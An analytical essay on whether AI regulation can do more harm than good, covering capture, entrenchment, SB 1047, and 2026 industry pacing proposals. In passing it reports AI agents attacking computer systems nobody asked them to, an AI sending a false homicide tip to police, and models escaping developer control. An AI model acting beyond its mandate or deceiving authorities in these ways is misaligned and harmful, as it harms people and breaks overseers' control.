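# Can AI regulation do more harm than good? Capture, entrenchment and premature rules

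## What iatrogenic regulation means

Iatrogenic regulation is regulation that does more harm than it prevents. The adjective comes from medicine, where it describes injuries that a treatment causes. Critics have argued, often without using the word, that the European Union's AI Act and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, would do more harm than they prevent. This argument does not assume that lawmakers had bad motives.

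### The medical idea and its spread

Some harm of this kind is routine. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed more than 30,000 New York State hospital records and found treatment injuries in 3.7% of stays; 14% of those injuries were fatal (summarised in Wiener 1998, *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*). Hospitals accept this harm because their treatments do far more good. The troubling cases are treatments that do more harm than good overall, without anyone noticing for years.

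Heart-rhythm drugs were such a case. Many patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and studies had linked irregular rhythms to between a quarter and a half of sudden cardiac deaths. In the 1980s doctors therefore widely prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1987 researchers began a trial that counted deaths instead of beats. In *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Leefmann (2021) recounts that 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died over an average follow-up of ten months, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped that arm of the trial in April 1989. The full report, on 1,498 patients, confirmed that more patients died on the drugs, according to Lane and Tinker (2017) in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*.

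An earlier warning came from a 1980 trial of a related drug, in which 9 of the 49 patients given the drug died, compared with one patient on placebo. The investigators attributed the difference to chance and did not publish the results until 1993, according to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, applied the idea well beyond medicine in his book *Antifragile* (2012). In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *Iatrogenics*, he uses the word for a net loss, the damage from a treatment in excess of its benefits, and his example is removing tonsils from children who did not need the operation. This is narrower than ordinary medical usage, which counts any injury from treatment. He calls it naive interventionism when people act without knowing where the harm starts to exceed the benefit. On this account, they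 do so because the benefit is visible and arrives early, while the harm arrives late and has several possible causes, so nobody traces it back to the person who acted, who by then is getting credit. Derek Sivers's notes on *Antifragile* add that "look what I did for you" is easier to sell than "look what I avoided for you".

Taleb would put the burden of proof on whoever intervenes. Farnam Street offers a strict rule of thumb that the benefits of intervening should exceed those of leaving things alone by orders of magnitude, to allow for harms nobody has spotted. Life-saving treatment easily meets this standard. The principle is not a case for abolishing rules. Taleb describes how the Dutch town of Drachten became safer after removing its street signs but, according to Sivers's notes, warns against generalising from this to all of a society's rules.

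He was wrong to write, in a remark that The Week's *Our iatrogenics problem* reproduces, that the notion was quite absent from discussion outside medicine. Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, had applied it to government fourteen years earlier, and cited a 1993 essay by Daniel Patrick Moynihan called "Iatrogenic Government". Wiener distinguishes the target risk, which a rule is meant to reduce, from the countervailing risks that the rule creates. For example, according to American figures from 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children.

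Wiener's conclusion is milder than Taleb's. He argues that regulators should aim for the largest possible difference between the risk they remove and the risk they add, so he rejects both "do no harm" as a standard and ignoring side effects. He was also almost sure that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, though he concedes in a footnote that this is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules.

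### The test as an inequality

Wiener's difference can be put as a test. A rule is iatrogenic when

C > p × S × r

where C is the harm the rule causes, p the probability of the harm it is aimed at, S the size of that harm, and r the share of it that the rule removes. Both kinds of airbag pass, although the driver's side saved about 79 people for each one it killed and the passenger's side only about five.

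Deaths from airbags could be counted, but every term in the calculation for an AI rule is an estimate, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a safety rule costs society $400 million in delayed products and abandoned projects, and there is a 2% chance of a serious AI accident costing $50 billion. If the rule would cut that risk by a fifth, the expected harm prevented is 0.02 × $50 billion × 0.2, or $200 million. The rule is iatrogenic because it does twice as much harm as it is expected to prevent.

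If the accident would instead cost $500 billion and nothing else changes, the rule prevents $2 billion of expected harm, five times its cost. The rule breaks even if the accident would cost $100 billion. Two people can therefore agree about what a rule costs and how well it works, but disagree about whether to pass it because they assume accidents of different sizes.

The share of the danger that a rule removes, r, matters just as much as the size of the danger. If the rule tests for the wrong thing and r is 1% instead of 20%, it prevents only $100 million of expected harm, even for the $500 billion accident, and is iatrogenic again.

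Taleb's point about hidden harm applies to C, since nobody sees the product that a rule kept off the market. But nobody sees the accident that a rule prevented either, and legislators get little thanks for preventing it. It would therefore take further argument to show that safety rules have the asymmetry he describes in medicine, where the benefit is visible and the harm is hidden.

### Capture, entrenchment and prematurity

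Critics of AI regulation give three reasons for expecting it to do more harm than good. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are steered towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in 1971. Entrenchment occurs when a rule protects established firms from competitors, whether or not anyone intended it. This typically happens through fixed compliance costs, which are about the same for small and large firms. A premature rule is a binding rule that lawmakers adopt before they understand the risk, or how to measure it, well enough to target it. Lawmakers are tempted to act early because a technology is easiest to control when people know least about it, a problem known as David Collingridge's dilemma.

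Capture, entrenchment and premature regulation are separate claims and need separate evidence. A legislature free of industry influence could still require an audit that a large firm can easily afford and a small one cannot, which would be entrenchment without capture. A premature rule may help nobody if it makes every firm pay for a test that measures nothing useful.

Capture can also occur without entrenchment, and the heart drugs may be an example. Leefmann, following the philosopher Bennett Holman, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies jointly organised the conference that settled what the companies had to prove. The cardiologist who led the expert panel had company support, and he headed off critical discussion. The conference accepted suppression of extra beats as a sufficient measure, although several FDA members acknowledged that it did not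 guarantee any benefit to patients. This test was cheaper for every company with a drug to sell, including newcomers.

In the inequality, entrenchment adds to C, while prematurity mainly lowers r. Capture can do either. So proof that a company lobbied for a rule does not show that the rule shuts out rivals, and a rule can be badly aimed without anyone having lobbied for it.

### Where Taleb lets precaution take over

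Two years after *Antifragile*, Taleb limited how far its burden of proof counts against regulators. Taken alone, it looks like a general argument against them. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, divide risks into two classes. They want ordinary cost-benefit reasoning where harm stays local and recoverable. They reserve precaution for harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, which they call ruin. In those cases, whoever proposes the risky action must show that it is almost certainly safe.

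They argue that a small chance of ruin, a loss as final as a gambler losing everything and being unable to play again, becomes a near-certainty if the risk is taken often enough. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin over n independent exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At one in ten thousand per exposure, that is about 63% after ten thousand exposures. They also treat the harm of ruin as infinite, because it lasts for all future time, so no finite benefit can balance it. In the inequality above, S then has no upper bound, and the right-hand side outgrows any C as long as r is above zero.

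Because infinite stakes can justify almost anything, Taleb and his co-authors confine the principle to harms that are both systemic and fat-tailed, meaning that a single extreme event can outweigh all the others together. They argue that this excludes small-scale nuclear power, since its accidents are local and well studied. They include genetically modified crops because these spread uncontrollably and farmers plant the same variety over huge areas, though many biologists would dispute that judgement. In a blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, suggested that the principle could usefully be restated in terms of trade-offs. That would bring it closer to Wiener's position, but it would lose the sharp boundary that gives it its force.

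The paper does not mention AI, but other writers have applied its argument there. Kolt (2024) writes of "algorithmic black swans", borrowing Taleb's term for rare, extreme and unforeseen events. His examples include drug-discovery tools that could design chemical weapons. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, treats AI as a case for precaution. He recommends a maximin strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, and relies on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more.

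Tokson is answering *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter by computer scientists, which holds that such figures have no basis because nothing like AI-caused extinction has ever happened. He replies that the scenario breaks into steps with precedents, whose estimated probabilities can be multiplied: machines already beat people in narrow domains, AI systems already pursue goals their makers did not intend, and more capable species have often driven others extinct. The precedents show that each step is conceivable but are a poor guide to how likely it is, and multiplying three rough estimates gives an even rougher one. Maximin is attractive here because it needs no exact number, but it supports regulation only if the worst case under regulation is milder than the worst case without it. Somebody who expects rules to push development towards less careful developers would not accept that. Tokson allows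 that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it impedes probably outweigh AI's harms.

On the other side, *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that precautionary frameworks suit generative models badly and favors regulating particular applications case by case. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, also wants regulators to treat AI risk as a set of trade-offs and warns against "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a tiny probability of a vast loss overrides every other consideration. Lind (2026) makes a blunter version of the case in the title *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*.

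AI may not belong entirely on one side. Taleb and colleagues place nuclear power on different sides according to its quantity, and AI seems at least as divisible. A faulty program for sorting job applications does harm that a court can find and a company can repair, whereas a model able to help with a biological weapon might do harm that nobody can repair. Lawmakers who want to treat the two differently need a dividing line, and many have looked to the size of the model. A compute threshold is a legal cut-off set by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It mostly applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, complicate regulation because they widen competition but nobody can recall them once they are released.

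### Who is intervening?

The burden of proof falls on the intervener, so it matters who counts as one. Critics of regulation take the intervener to be the state. Kevin Corcoran, writing on the economics site Econlib in 2024, imagines a layman locked in a medical warehouse with a very sick stranger. Because there are many more ways to harm a body than to heal it, whatever the layman injects will probably make the stranger worse. Corcoran would still let him bandage a wound, and by analogy would let governments enforce property rights and forbid violence. He also quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who compares policymakers to medieval doctors, though Corcoran thinks Huemer is slightly too harsh.

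But the argument depends on ignorance and complexity, which are also present when a company releases a system whose abilities it does not fully understand. On that view, the technology is the drug and its maker is the doctor. Reich (2026), the former US labor secretary, asked why AI should escape the rules that govern other dangerous products. Rao (2026) reported in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that a researcher often described as a godfather of AI argued for approaching it like medicine or aviation. Sharma (2025) takes the comparison furthest in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*. She would license AI engineers as a profession, partly because she thinks governments are too slow and too open to industry's influence to do the job alone.

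Corcoran's side can reasonably answer that one company's mistake teaches its competitors something, whereas a statute binds every firm at once and may be hard to repeal. Taleb and colleagues emphasize this contrast between bottom-up tinkering and top-down design. But the contrast holds only as long as the company's mistakes stay local, which is the point in dispute.

Their paper warns that adding an intervention to ward off a threat tends to create new dangers, and it prefers removing the activity that produces the threat. Read strictly, that favours halting a ruinous technology over imposing reporting duties on it, which is awkward both for people who want such duties and for people who want to build the technology unhindered. The paper does allow barriers that stop a shock from spreading, and actions whose global harm has been properly evaluated, so testing before release could qualify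 if the tests were good enough.

Drug law places the burden of proof on the maker, as it did in the 1980s. The makers of the heart-rhythm drugs met that burden using a measure they had helped to choose.

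## Regulatory capture and the AI companies that ask for rules

Economists have a theory of why regulators help the companies they regulate, as the FDA helped the makers of the heart-rhythm drugs. Critics apply this theory to the AI executives who have asked governments to regulate their companies.

### How an industry comes to steer its own rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler treated regulation as something an industry acquires because it is profitable. A government can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A few companies each gain a lot from this, while the cost is spread thinly across many people. Suppose a licensing rule adds $2 a year to what each of 100 million customers pays for AI services, and five licensed companies share the extra $200 million. Each company gains $40 million a year, enough to keep a permanent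 office in the capital to defend the rule. Hardly any customer will fight over $2. Legislators therefore hear mostly from the companies, and the rule can survive even if it benefits nobody else.

Few legislators would openly vote to enrich a few companies, but the economist Bruce Yandle argued in 1983 that a moral campaign for the same law can give them a better reason. His example was laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to shut for a day, though the two groups never had to meet. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI, casting people who fear a catastrophe as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. In Yandle's model, a company can profit from a sincere campaign whether or not the campaigners are right, and Sunday closing may well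 have reduced drunkenness.

Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge. To regulate AI models, an official has to know what they can do and how developers test them, and most of the people who know this work for the developers. Even without any bribe or threat, the official can end up adopting the industry's measures and its view of the problem. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety rules are especially exposed to capture. The worry is plausible because the technology changes faster than officials can learn it, and because the worst harms have never happened, so nobody can check a rule by counting deaths.

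### What researchers have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about American policy on general-purpose AI. They count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Lobbying that improves a rule does not count, nor does a bad rule that officials devised on their own.

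Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and the selective release of information in nine. The industry's high status among officials and its influence over the media came up in seven each. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Wei and colleagues say in a footnote, however, that most commentators on AI governance use "capture" for Stigler's case, in which established firms support strict rules to block newcomers.

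The study is small, and it records what experts believe about influence rather than how often influence succeeds. None of the interviewees came from the industry.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, which they coded by hand. The most common were attempts to frame the public debate and what they call elusion of law, which covers both violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

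All three are arguments against rules. But the count depends on what journalists chose to report, and the same team devised and applied the categories. It also covers more than capture as Wei and colleagues use the term. A company that defends a doubtful reading of copyright law may be wrong, or may win in court, without having influenced any regulator.

Both studies therefore mostly describe capture that weakens or prevents rules. A company that stops a rule from passing may do great harm, but that harm isn't iatrogenic, because no rule caused it. A company that weakens a rule reduces r, the share of the danger that the rule removes, and may leave most of the compliance costs in place. A strict rule that shuts out rivals would support the iatrogenic charge most directly, but the experts worried about that less.

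### From licences to a slower frontier

The best-known request for strict rules came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should set up an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. Licensing is one of Stigler's own examples of capture, and OpenAI led the market at the time, though Altman added that the rules should not hold back small companies. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. If licensing was a plan to keep rivals out, OpenAI gave it up early, but the reversal also casts doubt on how firmly Altman held to his original safety warning.

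In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is himself a critic of central regulation, doubts such accusations in general and says that technology firms have seldom sought regulation to keep out competitors.

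Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. In September he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that

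1. every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
2. developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
3. democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised to match the commitment within a day.

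Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. Dave Karpf objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that when everybody slows down, the leader stays in front. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each of the proposals would benefit it. The government would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) raised the same concern from the political right in December, asking who stood to gain most from the rules.

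According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. That would protect most startups, but not a company about to catch up with the leaders.

### The antitrust exemption

Amodei's second step has a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks much like an agreement to produce less. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver to let competitors discuss safety. Governments would have to permit these discussions but would not have to take part.

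*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July, Senators Banks and Schiff had already backed a bipartisan bill with a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. Customers lose nothing when one company tells another about a new way to misuse models, but a common speed limit withholds better products from them and has to be justified by the danger it averts.

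On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. Stan notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as proof of intent.

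Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. If he is right, much of the work could go ahead without an exemption, and Congress could ask the companies to specify which conversations the existing options rule out.

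Competitors have objected too. Mills mentions Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, in connection with critics who think the proposals would partly serve to entrench the leading companies. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere would have to follow any standards those companies agreed on.

### The White House Accord

The companies got a voluntary arrangement first. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor them through internal controls, have a separate internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee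 in charge of oversight. The accord created no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Sacks had spent the previous autumn warning about a company that wanted to shape its own rules, but he was now praising an arrangement under which six companies would largely supervise themselves.

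This is close to what the interviewed experts feared, but it does not settle whether capture took place. Trump had his own reasons for opposing new rules, and under Wei and colleagues' definition, a policy that officials would have chosen anyway is not capture. The government also still makes some demands of AI companies. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was not optional.

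### Companies that want weaker rules, or none

Companies have also worked against regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and industry groups fought the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Joe Lonsdale. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, in February 2026. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023 and industry organisations employed 85% of them, though the count does not show what those lobbyists asked for.

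The companies' public proposals also conflict. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them, which differ most sharply on what should happen before a release.

| Company | Who would check a model | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new government agency | Yes, if the risk of catastrophic harm is significant |
| OpenAI | A larger version of an existing federal testing centre | Not addressed |
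| Google | A new body that industry funds and government supervises; developers certify themselves | No discretionary power to block |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator that licenses models and data centres | Yes, through the licence |
| Meta | Nobody; it would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training | No |

Meta argues that delaying a release by even a month could make the United States lose its lead. This table shows little sign of a single industry plot to keep out competitors, but each company could still be asking for the system that suits it. Microsoft's proposed licences come closest to Stigler's case, while Google's proposed self-certification under an industry-funded body looks more like the weak regulation that the experts feared.

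Anthropic's position became harder to interpret in October, when Politico obtained a leaked draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

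Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving it alone. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. But Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

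The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. A weak federal law on its own does little good, but one that cancels stronger state laws can leave people less safe than if it had never passed. The lost protection counts toward C, the harm that the rule causes.

Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill after it infuriated safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that congressional offices had wanted to see its published ideas in legislative language, and that some of the ideas about pacing were still too new to include. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but thinks a company offering this one as a starting point is roughly content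 with it.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development.

### Does the motive matter?

Sacks thought Anthropic wanted strict rules out of self-interest, and Hashim thought it wanted lenient ones for the same reason. Self-interest explains very little if it can account for both, so anyone who makes this accusation should say what evidence would count against it.

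Comparing what a company says in public with what it asks for in private is a useful check on its sincerity. Anthropic's published framework would give an agency explicit power to block a release, whereas under its draft legislation the government would have to win in court to block one. The difference deserves an explanation, but it doesn't prove insincerity on its own, because a sincere company might draft what it thinks Congress could pass.

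The burdens a company accepts also help show whether it is sincere. Anthropic gave outside evaluators desks, laptops and the right to publish their findings before any law required it. This is some evidence of sincerity, but weaker than it looks, because the company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. Supporting a law that would still bind the company if it fell behind its rivals would be stronger evidence. Amodei has worked on AI risks since at least 2016, before Anthropic existed, but nobody has yet seen whether he would ask for a limit on the pace of AI development while a rival was ahead.

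Those who allege regulatory capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some allegations that seem to serve the companies making them, including statements by Andreessen's firm and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. An investor in AI startups, or a company that gives its models away, may profit if legislators come to see every safety rule as an attempt at capture.

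A rule can be good even if its supporters have bad motives. An audit that would prevent a disaster at a reasonable cost would do so whoever proposed it and whatever they hoped to gain. Motives matter when legislators have to take a company's word. An AI company may be the main source for how likely a disaster is, how well a test works and what compliance would cost, and it can skew these estimates in its own favor. Its motives matter less the more of these estimates outsiders can check.

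*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, treats capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Only strong capture can make a rule do more harm than good. Carpenter and Moss also think good design can limit capture, so a captured rule might be repaired instead of repealed.

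Embedded evaluators are a good example of a proposal that needs repair. Karpf predicts that they will either depend on Anthropic's backers for competitive salaries or earn far less than the people they are checking, and then apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, and says that bank supervisors succeed only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He proposes public enforcement. Anthropic's framework includes a partial remedy, which is to assign assessors at random. This would stop a company from choosing a lenient evaluator, but evaluators could still hope to work there.

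## SB 1047 and the cost of compliance for small developers and open models

A law that required embedded evaluators would be a bigger burden on a small company than on Anthropic. Critics made this argument about entrenchment most forcefully against SB 1047, and also said the bill would stop companies from releasing open-weight models.

### How a fixed cost favours large firms

Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $2 million a year in auditors, lawyers and testing staff. A company with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.01% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would pay 20%, which could easily be more than its profit.

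Lawmakers can exempt companies with revenue below, say, $500 million. The start-up then pays nothing, but a company just under the threshold has a reason to stay there. If its profit margin is 20%, growing from $499 million to $501 million adds $400,000 of profit but triggers a $2 million compliance bill. Its revenue has to reach about $510 million before it earns more than it did while exempt. A company that doubles its revenue every year would hardly notice this, but one growing more slowly might.

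A compute threshold covers different companies than a revenue threshold does. A start-up with $10 million in revenue might spend $120 million of its investors' money on training one large model. A revenue threshold would exempt it, but a compute threshold probably would not. The $2 million would again be 20% of its revenue, but less than 2% of what it had just spent on training, which is arguably the fairer comparison.

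Direct costs like these are small compared with the harms at stake. If the law covers five companies, they pay $10 million a year in total. If the chance of a $50 billion accident is 2% a year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and the law would need to prevent only 1% of that to cover its direct costs. A serious case that such a law does more harm than good therefore has to rest on indirect effects, such as companies that never start and models that nobody releases.

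### What happened under the GDPR

The closest measurements of those indirect costs come from research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site loaded.

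One week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so an index of concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. But vendor use had been growing for years, and the researchers had no clean control group, so they couldn't tell how much it would have grown without the law.

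The websites dropped the small vendors, possibly because a well-known vendor looked legally safer. They did so even though regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Fixed costs may therefore not have been the cause.

In a second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported much larger effects. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as steeply, so the loss was not limited to unpopular apps. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

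Google's removal of outdated apps is another explanation for the exits. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, point out that Google had announced this purge, its first on that scale, in December 2017. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store on a single day in late March, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store had no comparable drop in its total.

The fall in entry is harder to dismiss because it also happened on Apple's store, according to Janßen and colleagues. It began in 2017, which they attribute to developers anticipating the law, though a maturing market might have produced the same decline. The most direct evidence that the law was the cause is their survey of 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

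These numbers do not apply directly to AI safety laws, because the GDPR reaches almost any firm that handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with one app, whereas SB 1047 would have reached a handful of companies. The behaviour of the websites may be more relevant. A bank worried about its own liability could prefer a famous AI supplier to an obscure one, even if the law fully exempts the obscure one.

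### What SB 1047 required

Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins in August 2024. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

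Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test for "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The developer had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed and give California's attorney general the full version on request.

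SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to test it before release and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have had to report any safety incident within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside firm for a yearly audit.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fine would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and a court order.

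Mowshowitz, who defended the bill, summed up most of its requirements in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This fairly describes the safety protocol but understates the ban on releasing dangerous models, which mattered most for open weights.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The final bill defined "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a model and all copies that the developer controlled, so developers did not have to switch off copies that other people had downloaded. The bill limited the duty to report incidents in a similar way for copies and modified versions.

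Other duties had no such limit:

- The developer had to test whether modified versions of its model posed an unreasonable risk.
- It had to take reasonable care that safeguards would stop those versions from causing critical harm.
- It had to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that harm by those versions could be traced to them.
- It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that such a version would cause critical harm.

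A closed developer can watch for misuse and cut off the user, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Under SB 1047, an open-weight developer would therefore have had to show that its model was acceptably safe even with the safeguards removed, which is easy for a weak model and may be impossible for a very capable one. The bill required "reasonable care" rather than a guarantee of safety, but a court could have compared the developer's precautions with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models, including closed ones.

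SB 1047's definition of a modified version also had a gap. It included copies fine-tuned below the compute threshold only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded a copy fine-tuned for $1,000, though cheap fine-tuning is the most likely way to strip out safeguards. This looks like a drafting error, and it would have left open-weight developers unsure how much they were responsible for.

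Amendments had already removed much of what critics disliked. Early versions could cover a model trained with less computing power if it performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. The sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, added the $100 million floor and limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. In August he dropped a proposed regulatory agency and the threat of perjury charges, and replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. He also narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

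### Critics and supporters

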